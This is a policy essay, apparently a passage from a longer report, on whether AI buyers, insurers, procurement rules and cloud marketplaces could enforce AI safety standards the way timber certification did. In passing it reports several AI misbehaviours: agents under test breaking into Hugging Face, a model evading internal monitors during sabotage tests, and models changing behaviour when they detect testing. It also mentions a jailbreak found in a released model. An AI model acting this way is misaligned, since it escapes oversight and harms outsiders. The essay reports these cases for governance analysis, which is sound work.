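Most insurers don't seem to be in a position to set conditions for AI yet. In a July 2026 report that AIUC wrote with researchers from Anthropic and OpenAI, more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI was in "silent" cover, meaning ordinary policies that neither mention AI nor exclude it, according to PYMNTS. An insurer that hasn't noticed it is covering an AI agent can't set conditions for it. Some people in the industry told the Financial Times that such warnings were overblown and part of a campaign to sell new policies. AIUC sells such policies, so the 90% figure needs independent confirmation.

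Lloyd's of London introduced cover in 2025 for losses from AI "hallucinations", false statements that a model presents as fact. Such cover gives insurers a reason to care how a product behaves. The same AIUC report estimated that an AI catastrophe could cause around $100 billion in direct damage, and far more if insurers then withdrew cover. Insurers therefore have more reason than most buyers to care about dangers to outsiders, provided they would have to pay for the damage. But they could also exclude catastrophes from their policies, which would leave them no reason to ask about safety.

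### Governments' purchasing rules

The White House's Office of Management and Budget set the US government's current rules for buying AI in two April 2025 memos, M-25-21 and M-25-22. Contracts must bar a supplier from training its commercial models on an agency's non-public data without explicit consent. Agencies must protect themselves against dependence on one supplier, and should favour American products. If a system's output would be a main basis for decisions that affect people's rights or safety, the agency must test the system before use, assess its impact and ensure that a human can oversee it.

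Whether that last rule applies depends on what the agency does with the system. A model used to sort benefit claims is covered, but the same model used to summarise meetings may not be, even though it could help an attacker just as much.

A third memo, in December 2025, followed an executive order against what the administration called "woke AI". It told agencies to buy only language models that meet two principles, truth-seeking and ideological neutrality, and to write this requirement into contracts. Suppliers must provide documents such as the model's usage policy and a system card, the report that developers publish about a model's training and tests. A system card may describe tests of dangerous capabilities, but the memo's purpose was to check for bias.

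States have their own rules. California issued purchasing guidelines for generative AI in March 2024, after a September 2023 executive order. Suppliers have to disclose that their product contains generative AI, and the department buying it has to assess the risk before signing a contract. As in the federal rules, the assessment mainly covers risks to the state's data, services and residents.

In March 2025, a group of procurement experts working with the European Commission revised a set of model clauses that cities and other public buyers can choose to put in their AI contracts. The full version is for systems that the AI Act treats as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants, and a lighter version is for the rest. The full version covers risk management, the quality of training data, record-keeping, human oversight, accuracy and security, so a buyer can require these by contract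 before the law requires them. If a buyer names ISO/IEC 42001 as proof, it must also accept equivalent evidence, under the same rules that stopped ministries from insisting on FSC.

### Which requirements cover dangers to outsiders

The table shows how far each set of requirements goes. "Outsiders" here means people who could be harmed when someone other than the buyer uses a very capable model, not people the buyer's own system serves or evaluates.

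| Requirement | Buyer's data and liability | Behaviour of the product | Dangers to outsiders |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SOC 2, ISO/IEC 27001 | Main subject | Not covered | Not covered |
| Microsoft's supplier rules | Covered | Error rates, failures, defences | Ban on prohibited practices |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Partly | Management only | Company assesses effects on society, with no set limit |
| AIUC-1 | Covered | Adversarial tests | Guardrails against serious misuse |
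| US federal memos, 2025 | Covered | Tests for sensitive uses, neutrality | Not required |
| EU model clauses, full version | Covered | Main subject | Not covered |

AIUC-1 goes furthest, because its society section includes guardrails against using the agent for cyberattacks or to cause chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear harm. But a company that builds a customer-service agent on another developer's model can presumably rely largely on that developer's safeguards. The certificate then confirms that one product is hard to misuse, but does not show whether the developer tested the model for dangerous abilities, protects it from theft or would delay a release that it found unsafe.

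Other documents deal with those questions. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, has a chapter on severe risks from the most capable models, and several developers have published safety frameworks. Developers sign the code mainly to show regulators that they comply with the AI Act. None of the purchasing rules above requires them to sign it, though a bank could make signing a condition of sale at little cost, as B&Q did with FSC certification.

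### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In early 2026 one very large buyer, the US defence department, wanted its supplier to have fewer restrictions. It asked Anthropic for access to Claude for "all lawful purposes", but Anthropic's terms of use barred fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. Anthropic refused in February to remove those limits, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*.

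On 3 March the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two separate laws. He barred its products from the supply chain for the department's contracts (Steptoe, *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA*, 2026). The department then asked contractors to certify that they were not using Anthropic's products.

Anthropic challenged the designations in two courts and got opposite results:

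| | Title 10, section 3252 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act (FASCSA) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who can pose the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Court | Federal district court, San Francisco | Federal appeals court, Washington |
| Ruling | Unlawful, August 2026 | Lawful, by two votes to one, 25 September 2026 |
| Position in November 2026 | Court order blocks it | In force while Anthropic seeks a rehearing |

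The California judge, Rita Lin, found that the department had retaliated against Anthropic for its public statements and that Anthropic's products were not a meaningful threat to national security (Kelley 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'*). The Washington court found that Anthropic's refusal of a contract term, not its advocacy, had prompted the decision, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*. It accepted that Anthropic had no hostile motive but ruled that FASCSA doesn't require one, which the dissenting judge disputed.

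The department's argument was about reliability. According to Steptoe, it cited an agency where the model had refused researchers' requests, and a possible operation that Anthropic had said would break its terms. It feared that people could die if the model refused to cooperate during a mission. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes that Anthropic had since resolved the refusals, and that the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the deployed model. The court still thought it enough to uphold the designation that Anthropic trains the model and could in theory send updates.

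A refusal can therefore count as a safety feature or a defect, depending on the buyer. Anthropic's limits were partly meant to protect third parties, such as people under surveillance, but the department considered them a fault in the product's behaviour.

The two sides also describe the limits differently. On 20 November Emil Michael, the department's technology chief, told CNBC that Anthropic's terms ruled out "battlefield management applications" and "weapons development" (Freedom Bunker, *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk*, 2026). Those limits are much broader than a ban on fully autonomous weapons. Michael also said the department was not using Claude for war or supply chain activities. Earlier in the year, though, the military had used Claude to support operations in the Iran war even after the talks collapsed, so the department evidently found it hard to replace immediately.

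On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling leaves American companies open to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The government opposed the request on 18 November, saying the case raised no broadly significant legal question (Foretek 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). On 20 November, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (Morse 2026) predicted that the full court would probably agree to rehear the case, because it had reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The court had not announced a decision by that date.

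The designation also affects companies that use Claude. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* advises defence contractors to look for indirect as well as direct uses, since a subcontractor's software may contain Claude. Mondaq notes that a contractor has no duty to remove the products until a contracting officer tells it to in writing. The requirement passes from firm to firm like FSC's chain of custody, except that it pushes a supplier to give up a rule instead of adopting one.

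### Lost sales and changed products

The best-known loss of business over AI safety terms therefore happened to a company that kept its restrictions. Anthropic says the exclusion cost it billions of dollars, but no court has confirmed that estimate, and the company had a reason to put the figure high while suing. It still listed on the Nasdaq on 19 November and raised $81.3 billion, which Adevărul calls a record. Like Alaska's salmon processors, Anthropic could refuse a large customer because it had many others.

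Evidence that buyers have made suppliers safer is much thinner. Microsoft's rule gives suppliers a strong reason to fix faults before an assessor signs the letter, but the program guide gives no figures for suppliers marked red, orders lost or products changed. Sensiba called Cresta an ideal client but did not say whether the audit had led Cresta to change its agent. Most of the claims that buyers now insist on certificates come from companies that sell audits or have just passed one. Dattani said that legal liabilities had held back the use of AI at larger companies, which would help explain why a supplier might pay for AIUC-1, but he sells a product meant to solve that problem. A survey of how many purchases companies had turned down because the supplier lacked a certificate would be better evidence than a list of certificate holders.

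In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for their hacking skills broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. This was the best test of whether buyers cared about dangers to outsiders, and there is no clear evidence that customers changed their contracts or questionnaires afterwards. Some insurers may have reacted, since Insurance Journal ran the headline "As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Adapt Policies" on 31 August. AIUC-1 grew that autumn, but this is not good evidence of a reaction, because Sensiba already had provisional accreditation in the summer and AIUC had launched the standard a year earlier.

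Buyers would also have learned little about this risk from existing certificates. The agents that broke in were part of OpenAI's own testing, not a product a customer had bought. AIUC-1 covers agents that a company sells or uses, so a customer worried about a repeat would have to ask OpenAI how it contains its unreleased models.

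## Conditions for listing AI models in cloud marketplaces, 2023 to 2026

A bank can use Claude or OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra through the cloud company that already runs its servers, without an account with Anthropic or OpenAI. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, has sold other companies' models through Bedrock since 2023. Microsoft's catalogue is called Foundry, and Google offers Claude through its Agent Platform.

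Cloud model marketplaces put cloud companies in a position like B&Q's. If a cloud company listed only models whose developers had met a safety standard, it would put pressure on every developer that wanted to reach its customers.

### How a bank uses a model through its cloud

The usual arrangement has four steps:

1. The bank chooses a model from the catalogue and accepts the terms that come with it.
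2. Its software sends a prompt, such as a complaint to summarise, to the cloud company instead of the developer.
3. The cloud company runs the model on its own machines and returns the answer.
4. The cloud company charges by the token, a fragment of a word. For short requests to Astra, Microsoft charges $10 per million tokens sent and $50 per million received.

The bank gains because it has already checked its cloud company's security. It may also have promised to spend a certain amount with the cloud company, and Amazon (2026) lets customers count their use of OpenAI's models towards that amount. A bank that has committed $10 million to AWS and used only $8 million can try Astra with the remaining $2 million.

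The bank can also rent machines from the cloud company and run an open-weight model on them, meaning a model whose trained parameters anyone can download. Foundry lists more than 1,900 models, and AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Marketplace* offers over 100 in addition to Bedrock's main selection.

### Who sells the model

Some developers sell their models through the cloud under their own contracts, while in other cases the cloud company is the seller. AWS's *Serverless Third-Party Models on Amazon Bedrock* gives examples of both, and Microsoft publishes the extra terms for models it sells itself.

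| Model and cloud | Seller | Whose rules the customer accepts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude on Bedrock | Anthropic | Anthropic's, including its usage policy |
| Qwen, from Alibaba, on Bedrock | AWS | AWS's, plus Alibaba's licence |
| Grok, from xAI, on Foundry | Microsoft | Microsoft's, plus xAI's acceptable use policy |
| Llama, from Meta, on Foundry | Microsoft | Microsoft's, plus Meta's restrictions |

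Anthropic keeps a good deal of control over customers it reaches through Bedrock. They must help it verify who they are and what they use Claude for, and it can suspend them for breaking its usage policy. Even when Microsoft is the seller, xAI and Meta can enforce their own terms against its customers. Developers also decide where the clouds may sell many of their models. According to Microsoft, Anthropic alone decided which Foundry customers got access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model with advanced hacking skills.

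Some of these terms protect outsiders better than the purchasing rules of most companies and governments do. Meta bars customers from using Llama for espionage or for military or nuclear purposes. Black Forest Labs, which makes image models, requires customers to filter out unlawful images or review images before distributing them, and to watch for abuse by their own users. But these terms only restrict what customers do with a model. They don't require the developer to test it for dangerous abilities or protect it from theft.

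Mistral, a French developer, forbids Foundry customers to test its models' security or bypass their moderation. The clause is sensible protection against attackers, but it also makes independent checking harder, because a cautious customer such as a bank is not allowed to test the defences for itself.

### Who pays for harm

Anthropic provides Claude "as is" and limits what a Bedrock customer can recover to the fees it paid in the previous 12 months. The customer can't recover lost profits or lost data. A shop that paid $200,000 a year for Claude and suffered $3 million in direct losses from a faulty answer could recover at most $200,000, or about 7%. The main exception is a claim that Claude or its output infringes someone's intellectual property, which Anthropic will defend at its own expense.

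An injured outsider never agreed to that limit and could still sue. But if the injury came from a use that broke Anthropic's usage policy, the customer has to defend Anthropic and pay any judgment against it. The cloud providers also leave most responsibility with the customer. AWS makes customers responsible for their inputs and the model's outputs. Microsoft expects them to choose a suitable model and set up their own safeguards.

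These contracts give developers and clouds little financial reason to worry about misuse by a customer, though both have other reasons, such as their reputations, possible lawsuits by victims, and regulation.

### What the clouds check before listing a model

Microsoft says it sells some of the models in Foundry itself, including ones from OpenAI, Meta, Mistral, xAI and the Chinese developer DeepSeek. It reviews these against its own responsible AI standards before offering them, and gives customers documents on their risks and limitations. Partners and community contributors provide the large majority of Foundry's models, including Claude, and Microsoft describes these as "typically validated by providers themselves".

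The amount of checking therefore depends on who sells the model, not on how dangerous it could be. Microsoft reviews models it sells itself, even ones far less capable than Claude, but relies mainly on Anthropic's own testing for Claude.

In certification terms, a developer that validates its own model is vouching for itself, and Microsoft's review is an inspection by the seller. Neither requires an outside auditor. In its overview of the catalogue, Microsoft does not name the tests in the review or the results needed to pass. It advises customers there to read any model cards (descriptions of a model and its limits) the developer has made available, but does not make publishing them a condition of listing. Microsoft is stricter about the AI it buys, and requires its AI suppliers to have an outside assessment or an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate.

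Microsoft also scans the software packages of the models it sells for flaws that could leak customers' data, but it does not scan every model in the catalogue, according to Microsoft's *Data, privacy, and security for use of models through the model catalog*. For many hosted language models, it switches on a filter for hate, self-harm, sexual and violent content by default, though customers can switch it off. The filter examines individual requests and answers, so it doesn't show customers what the model is able to do.

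AWS's guide to Bedrock Marketplace explains how to find, subscribe to and run a model, and mentions no safety test. AWS's *GPT-6 Astra* page refers readers to OpenAI's website for safety information on the company's flagship model. Cloud providers' private contracts with developers may contain stricter conditions, but customers get no assurance from conditions they can't read.

### A safety rule that customers resisted

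The best-documented safety condition in these marketplaces came from a developer. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, it required all customers, on its own platform and through all three clouds, to let it keep their prompts and answers for 30 days. It did so because some attackers spread their work over many sessions and accounts so that no single conversation looks suspicious.

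Bedrock enforced the rule automatically, without sending auditors to customers. AWS's *Data retention* explains that each customer has a setting for how AWS may handle its data, and Bedrock blocks requests to any model that doesn't accept that setting. Fable 5 accepted only one setting, which let AWS pass prompts and answers to Anthropic. Bedrock therefore blocked a bank that wanted nothing stored, unless it obtained an exception through its AWS account manager. AWS considered these exceptions with the developer for each account and model. This was much tighter control than timber retailers had over their suppliers, although it applied to customers instead.

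Many of those customers had chosen Bedrock because the developers never saw their data. InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026) quotes a German user who called the condition a "deal breaker". Another user, whose organisation holds health data that it can't legally share without a special contract, asked whether Anthropic would offer one through Bedrock. Chris Farris, a cloud security researcher at the consultancy Securosis, argued that Bedrock had stopped being a neutral broker between companies and developers. These complaints come from a few individuals, but Anthropic acknowledged that the policy had "real costs for us with customers".

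Anthropic then redesigned the rule. *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes its talks with more than 100 companies, including all the largest US banks. Under the new programme, customers can keep the stored data in their own cloud accounts. Automated systems look for serious misuse and send any warnings to the customer, whose staff review them. Until the programme is ready, eligible customers can use Fable 5 and its successor, Fable 5.1, with no stored data. AWS says this exemption runs to the end of 2026 on Bedrock.

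The rule also changed for other Bedrock customers. When Fable 5.1 arrived in September, AWS kept the data and Amazon staff did any human review, so nothing had to go to Anthropic. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* now describes the same arrangement for Fable 5.

Buyers therefore changed how a developer handled a safety measure, but they did so to protect their own data. The new design may be nearly as safe in the most common cases. If a thief steals a bank's password and uses Claude to attack hospitals, for example, the bank has good reason to act on the warning. But if the bank's own managers are misusing the model, the warning may go to them. The temporary exemption is harder to defend, because Anthropic itself had argued that checking each conversation and then discarding the data was not enough. Anthropic presumably judged that the customers it exempted were unlikely to be attackers.

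Anthropic applied the original rule on every platform, so customers could not avoid it by changing clouds, but they could switch to another developer. For Astra, AWS keeps only the traffic that its automated checks flag, for up to 30 days, and shares none of it with OpenAI. Amazon listed the absence of data sharing among the main points of its Astra announcement. A developer with strict rules therefore risks losing customers to a rival in the same catalogue.

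### The removal of Fable 5

Fable 5 became unavailable on every cloud three days after it went on sale. Amazon's researchers had tested it and found what they considered a jailbreak that gave access to information useful in a cyberattack. Fortune (2026) reports that Amazon promptly told Anthropic. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the problem to White House officials during a call on another subject. They encouraged him to tell the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, which he did the same day.

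On 12 June the government spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model, according to The Decoder, which also reports that five other companies had raised concerns. Anthropic refused. That evening the government ordered it to suspend access for all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company could not comply without cutting off everyone, so it disabled Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the version without Fable's limits, and asked AWS to do the same. The government began to relax the order two weeks later.

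Anthropic argued that the technique had revealed only a few minor flaws, that other companies' models could find them without a jailbreak, and that no defence against jailbreaks is perfect. It had already spent thousands of hours testing the safeguards with the American and British governments and outside firms. Katie Moussouris, a security expert who reviewed Amazon's report at Anthropic's request, told Axios that the researchers had asked questions that ordinary defenders would ask (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026). Neither opinion is independent, because Anthropic had a product to defend and chose Moussouris as the reviewer. But the government's letter gave no details of its concern, so its side is hard to assess.

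The case shows that a cloud company with the staff, the access and a reason to look can find a possible fault in a model it sells, as Amazon did. AWS began selling Fable 5 on the day of its launch and stopped when Anthropic asked it to, after a government order, so the case does not show that a cloud company will remove a model on safety grounds.

Amazon's motives are unclear. It owns a large stake in Anthropic and earned money from Fable 5, so the removal hurt it. But it also sells its own models and has invested in OpenAI, and both could gain from Anthropic's trouble. Fortune's account of a chance remark during an unrelated call comes from people familiar with Amazon, who may have wanted to play down the company's role.

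### GPT-6 Astra on two clouds

Until April 2026 Microsoft was the only outside cloud company that could sell OpenAI's models. OpenAI and Microsoft revised their contract on 27 April, and AWS announced a limited preview of OpenAI's models the next day, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). When Astra came out in September, customers could get it from both:

| | Microsoft Foundry | Amazon Bedrock |
| --- | --- | --- |
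| First offered | 3 September, the day OpenAI released it | 8 September |
| Who could use it | Members of a limited access programme, in stages | Generally available |

Astra was a hard model for any gatekeeper to judge. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) calls it the first model to reach the company's "Critical" level for hacking, meaning that, with the right tools, it can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI reported that Astra resisted jailbreaks much better than its predecessor and stayed within its permissions more reliably, but that it could sometimes evade the company's internal monitors when testers told it to carry out certain sabotage tasks.

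When Microsoft announced GPT-6 Astra, it repeated OpenAI's description of the model as its "most aligned model to date" and noted that OpenAI planned to publish supporting evaluations, but it reported no test results of its own. AWS's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra is now generally available on Amazon Bedrock* (2026) focuses on the model's business uses and mentions AWS's controls for securing work and recording use. Either company may have tested Astra privately beforehand, as Amazon's researchers tested Fable 5, but neither told customers that it had.

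OpenAI set the main restriction, which at first let only a group of testers use Astra for advanced hacking work, according to eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra*. OpenAI had handled its earlier security models in much the same way. It offers those models on Bedrock at two levels, one for general defensive work and one for specialists (*Daybreak models are now available on AWS*, 2026). AWS grants access only to customers who have joined OpenAI's own programme for trusted users (AWS).

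It is less clear how OpenAI's monitoring works on another company's servers. OpenAI wrote that it watches for misbehaviour whenever Astra uses tools in "our external deployment". AWS customers don't have to share any data with OpenAI, so on Bedrock the monitoring would have to run inside AWS. OpenAI does not explain in its overview whether it does. A bank that relied on the overview when choosing Astra on Bedrock would have to ask which of those protections applied there.

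### Whether a cloud could insist

Cloud providers are promising gatekeepers for three reasons. There are few of them. Amazon, Google and Microsoft are the only outside clouds on Anthropic's list of places to use Fable 5. They already have contracts with the companies that buy AI. Software like Bedrock's data settings also lets them apply a condition to every request, whereas a timber retailer has to rely on certificates.

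The main argument against relying on the three clouds is that they have other interests in the same developers. In February 2026 Amazon invested $15 billion in OpenAI and announced plans for another $35 billion, and it also has a stake in Anthropic. Microsoft is a long-standing investor in OpenAI. All three clouds also offer their own models and earn money when customers run other developers' models on their machines. A cloud can therefore lose by delisting a company it partly owns, or gain by delisting a rival. If Microsoft removed Claude over a failed safety test that only Microsoft had seen, Anthropic could plausibly claim that the aim was to sell more of Microsoft's own models. The clouds would be more believable if an outside body set the test and published the result.

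A cloud may lose more than the developer when it delists a popular model. Suppose customers spend a hypothetical $2 billion a year on one developer's models through one cloud. The cloud threatens to delist the models unless an outside laboratory tests each new version. The developer refuses, and some customers follow its models to another cloud or to the developer's own service. The rest stay and spend as much as before on a different model.

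| Spending that follows the developer | Sales the developer loses | Sales the cloud loses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 30% | $1.4 billion | $0.6 billion |
| 50% | $1.0 billion | $1.0 billion |
| 70% | $0.6 billion | $1.4 billion |

These are total sales, before the cloud and the developer split the money. If customers care more about the model than about the cloud, the cloud's threat is weak, because carrying it out would hurt the cloud more than the developer. Existing contracts and security checks keep customers with their cloud. But switching has become easier, because Claude is available from all three clouds and OpenAI's models are now available from at least two.

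The test's price would hardly affect the developer's decision, since even a $5 million charge would be less than 1% of the developer's loss in any row. Delay could matter much more. If a new model brings in an extra $50 million a week, a six-week wait for the test result costs $300 million. The developer would still do better to accept one such wait a year than to lose $600 million of sales, provided that most of those sales were profit. With three new models a year, the delays would cost $900 million, and the developer would do better to leave the marketplace. A cloud provider that wanted developers to accept its condition would therefore need a test that is quick or that the laboratory can run before the planned release date.

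Small developers depend more on the clouds because few customers would follow them elsewhere, so a cloud could probably impose almost any test on them. But the most dangerous abilities tend to appear first in the leading models, which customers are least willing to give up. Open-weight models are even harder to control this way, because anyone who has downloaded one can keep running it on other machines after a cloud drops it from its catalogue.

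## Whether AI buyers could enforce safety standards as timber buyers did

Some researchers think buyers together could push developers towards safer practice even where a single cloud company might fail, and several cite certification in other industries as a precedent.

### The case for relying on buyers

The closest precedent is SOC 2, an accountant's report on how a software supplier protects data. Large companies began asking for it when choosing suppliers, and it became nearly compulsory although no law required it. Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues (2026) argue in *Closing the AI Trust Gap* that a certificate for AI could spread in the same way. Buyers can't tell a careful developer from one that only claims to be careful, so they discount everybody's claims and the careful developer gains nothing from its extra care. Voluntary disclosure doesn't solve this, because a developer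 that lists its model's weaknesses also reveals them to competitors and to anyone who wants to sue.

Tomei, Jain and Franklin add in *AI Governance through Markets* (2025) that many large companies hold back from using AI because they can't measure its risks, so developers have a commercial reason to offer proof. Their main example of a powerful buyer is the US military, whose annual budget of $916 billion lets it set security rules that suppliers in other countries also follow. Its cybersecurity certification has three levels with compulsory checks.

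*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) predicts more pressure from buyers if it becomes clearer who pays when AI causes damage. A company that would have to pay for a failure without insurance has reason to prefer a model that outsiders have audited.

Buyers can also act while legislatures are still debating. *Open Veins of Algorithmic Auditing* (2026) argues that purchasing requirements survive political cycles better than separate AI laws do. Britain's timber policy is a reason not to rely on this, because the government closed its advice service and stopped requiring reports in 2016.

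The idea predates today's AI models. A technical report from the Future of Humanity Institute, a former research centre at Oxford, argued that other institutions could enforce nominally voluntary AI standards. *Certification systems for machine learning* (Matus and Veale, 2022) argued that AI certification should build on sustainability schemes, because buyers in both fields can't easily observe the qualities that matter. Graeme Auld, one of Cashore's co-authors, drew on the same schemes in a 2022 paper on AI ethics, described in Carleton University's *Governing artificial intelligence through ethical standards*.

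Mueller and Yoo (2026), in *Taking Standards Seriously*, look instead to the standards behind earlier digital technologies. They call private standards the most promising "second-best" approach when practical limits rule out the ideal one. For safety, sustainability seems a closer comparison, because a model that ignores a safety standard works just as well as one that follows it. Phone makers have a strong reason to follow the Wi-Fi standard, since their phones couldn't connect without it.

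### Whose losses the buyer counts

Campaigners had to give timber retailers a reason to care about logging, but a bank buying an AI system already has a reason to ask about wrong refunds and leaked records. That incentive covers only the harms that affect the buyer.

Tomei and colleagues value an AI investment with a formula:

RAV = E(X) − λσ(X)

RAV is the risk-adjusted value, E(X) is the average return the buyer expects, σ(X) measures how widely the return could vary, and λ measures how strongly the buyer dislikes that uncertainty. E(X) leaves out harm to other people unless somebody adds it.

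In this invented example, a bank with λ = 0.5 chooses between an unaudited model and two audited ones that each cost it $1 million more. The last column is the bank's share of the expected harm to outsiders when that harm is divided among all the customers whose money supports the model.

| Model | Expected return | σ | Value to the bank | Share of harm to outsiders |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
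| Unaudited | $20m | $8m | $16m | $5m |
| Audit reduces the bank's own risk | $19m | $4m | $17m | $5m |
| Audit reduces harm to outsiders | $19m | $8m | $15m | $1m |

The bank pays for the audit that protects itself but won't spend $1 million on one that would prevent $4 million of harm to strangers. If it had to pay its share of that harm, it would choose the third model. Clearer liability could therefore have the effect hoped for in *Frontier AI Auditing*, but under current marketplace contracts the developer bears little of the cost and the customer has no duty to ask. Tomei and colleagues accept that market forces alone can't adequately protect society.

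Papakonstantinou and colleagues consider the objection that buyers may not care enough, since price, convenience, speed and brand drive many purchases. They propose building the certificate into purchasing rules, insurance prices and investors' checks. That would help when buyers forget to ask for a certificate, but not when they have no reason to want one. The proposal also emphasises proof that a system benefits the people it affects, so even a widely adopted certificate might provide little evidence of the harm a stranger could do with the model.

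Strong buyers may also want something other than safety. *Prompt Governance?* (2026) uses the US rules on truth-seeking and neutrality as a case study in how purchasing can shape a model's instructions. In its dispute with Anthropic, the Pentagon used its buying power against the company's restrictions.

### Timber's conditions applied to AI

Six conditions did much to decide whether buyers could enforce a rule in timber, fish and soy. AI meets them unevenly.

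| Condition | Where it helped | AI in late 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Concentrated buyers | Traders with about 90% of Amazon soy | Customers in many industries, though three large clouds resell models |
| Dependent suppliers | Furniture makers selling to British DIY chains | Small developers depend on the clouds, leading ones much less |
| A standard that auditors can check | Satellite images of soy fields | Procedures are checkable, dangerous abilities only partly |
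| A campaign target | B&Q, Home Depot, fast-food chains | The developers themselves are famous |
| Cheap compliance | 10p on a door | Testing is cheap for large developers, but delay isn't |
| Few other outlets | British paper mills that refused uncertified wood | Direct sales, foreign providers, open-weight models |

A buyers' group of banks could copy the 1991 timber group by promising that, by a set date, its members would use only models from audited developers. But banks, hospitals and software companies all buy the same models, so one industry's group would probably account for a modest share of any leading developer's sales. A group that covered most buyers would have more power, but like the soy traders, it could be accused of a collective boycott.

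AI developers are an easier target for campaigners in one respect, because many people know who makes ChatGPT, while few shoppers could have named the company that logged the wood in their bookshelf. This may not help much, because the forest protests moved retailers but mostly failed against logging companies, and AI developers are in the logging companies' position. A bank that buys AI is in a position closer to B&Q's, but campaigners would have to persuade its customers to worry about somebody else misusing a model.

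Center on Long-Term Risk's *Case studies of self-governance to reduce technology risk* (2021) found only six historical cases somewhat similar to AI in which private actors cooperated to reduce a technology's risks. Cooperation seemed more likely when the risk was obvious, the industry was small, gatekeepers such as large consumer-facing firms supported it, and the government looked ready to step in. AI's risks are more visible after this year's break-ins, and only a handful of companies build the leading models. But the threat of government action is weaker, because President Trump has resisted calls for new safety rules and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*.

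The cost of compliance depends on what an audit finds. A forest owner who fails can usually change some practices and keep selling, but an AI developer whose model fails may have to hold back a product in which it has invested heavily while its competitors release theirs.

### Sellers that can refuse

In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it intended to stop offering its models in Cursor, a coding assistant, and proposed 12 November as the cut-off date. Its announcement, "Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX", tied the decision to the change of owner. SpaceX's AI business makes Grok, which competes with OpenAI's models. Cursor's AIUC-1 certificate evidently did not protect it, since the decision depended on who owned the company.

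The decision is weak evidence of how OpenAI would respond to a bank that asked for an audit, because a bank isn't a competitor, but it shows that a leading developer can choose its customers. Timber suppliers rarely could, and Alaska's salmon processors did so only with the help of several large markets and a senator.

A developer's power to refuse buyers' demands depends partly on whether it has spare computing capacity. Suppose a developer sells $40 billion a year, 10% of it to a group of banks. The banks demand a test that delays each release, which costs the developer $900 million a year, the figure from the earlier cloud example. With spare capacity, the developer would lose $4 billion of sales by refusing. Even if only half of that were profit, it would lose less by accepting the test. But if other customers are waiting, it can sell them the same capacity. If they paid 1% less than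 the banks, refusing would cost only $40 million.

A buyers' group would therefore have the least power when strong models are scarcest. But scarcity can't fully explain why buyers have been silent about harms to third parties, because customers had enough power to get Anthropic to redesign its data-retention rule when their own data was at stake.

### No settled test of safety

In June 2026, OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* proposed a federal law requiring safety tests before release and yearly outside audits. Fatima Faisal Khan of the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, reviewed the proposal line by line and found that its main requirements, including a condition on procurement, depend on test methods and certified assessors that do not exist yet (Khan 2026). Researchers have no agreed way to measure how close AI is to improving itself or escaping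 human control. Khan says there are no agreed methods even for evaluating hacking skills or help with biological or nuclear weapons.

An auditor can check whether a developer followed its own safety framework, and the yearly audit in OpenAI's proposal would mostly do this. But a developer with a weak framework could pass, just as a company with poor products can hold an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. FSC's auditors, by contrast, check a forest against rules that the owner didn't write alone.

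Papakonstantinou and colleagues note that advanced models increasingly detect when they are being tested directly and change their behaviour. Forest audits don't have this problem, because a forest owner can tidy up the paperwork before an inspection but can't replace felled trees. Papakonstantinou and colleagues add that METR, the evaluation organisation, no longer considers capability tests before release sufficient on their own.

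An AI safety standard is still possible. B&Q made its promise before FSC existed, and the lack of a way to prove that its timber met the promise helped to bring FSC about. Buyers who asked for evidence of safety now could similarly help to pay for the methods needed to produce it. But foresters in 1991 already knew a good deal about managing forests, while AI researchers still disagree about how to recognise some of the dangers a standard would have to cover.

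If buyers ask only for "an audit", developers have reason to choose an easy one, as American timber companies chose the Sustainable Forestry Initiative. *Six lessons for an AI assurance profession to learn from other domains* (2023), published by the British government's Responsible Technology Adoption Unit, warns that a race to the bottom among certifiers could lead people to trust bad systems and lose trust in good certificates. One remedy it mentions is removing certification bodies that perform poorly.

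Who writes the test also matters. Khan objects that the federal testing centre, CAISI, would develop its methods with the companies it measures, so a neutral law could rest on benchmarks that suit those companies. But much of the expertise is inside them, so Khan recommends keeping the companies involved while publishing the methods and giving the public body final authorship.

Strict tests could also favour the largest developers. Khan describes them as a tollbooth for a start-up about to join the leading group. Fixed audit fees burden small forest owners in a similar way.

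### Where refused models could go

A palm oil trader can sell certified oil to strict buyers and ordinary oil to everyone else, but an AI developer usually sells the same model to all its customers. If a bank's audit led the developer to improve that model's safeguards, a student with a cheap subscription would get the safer model too.

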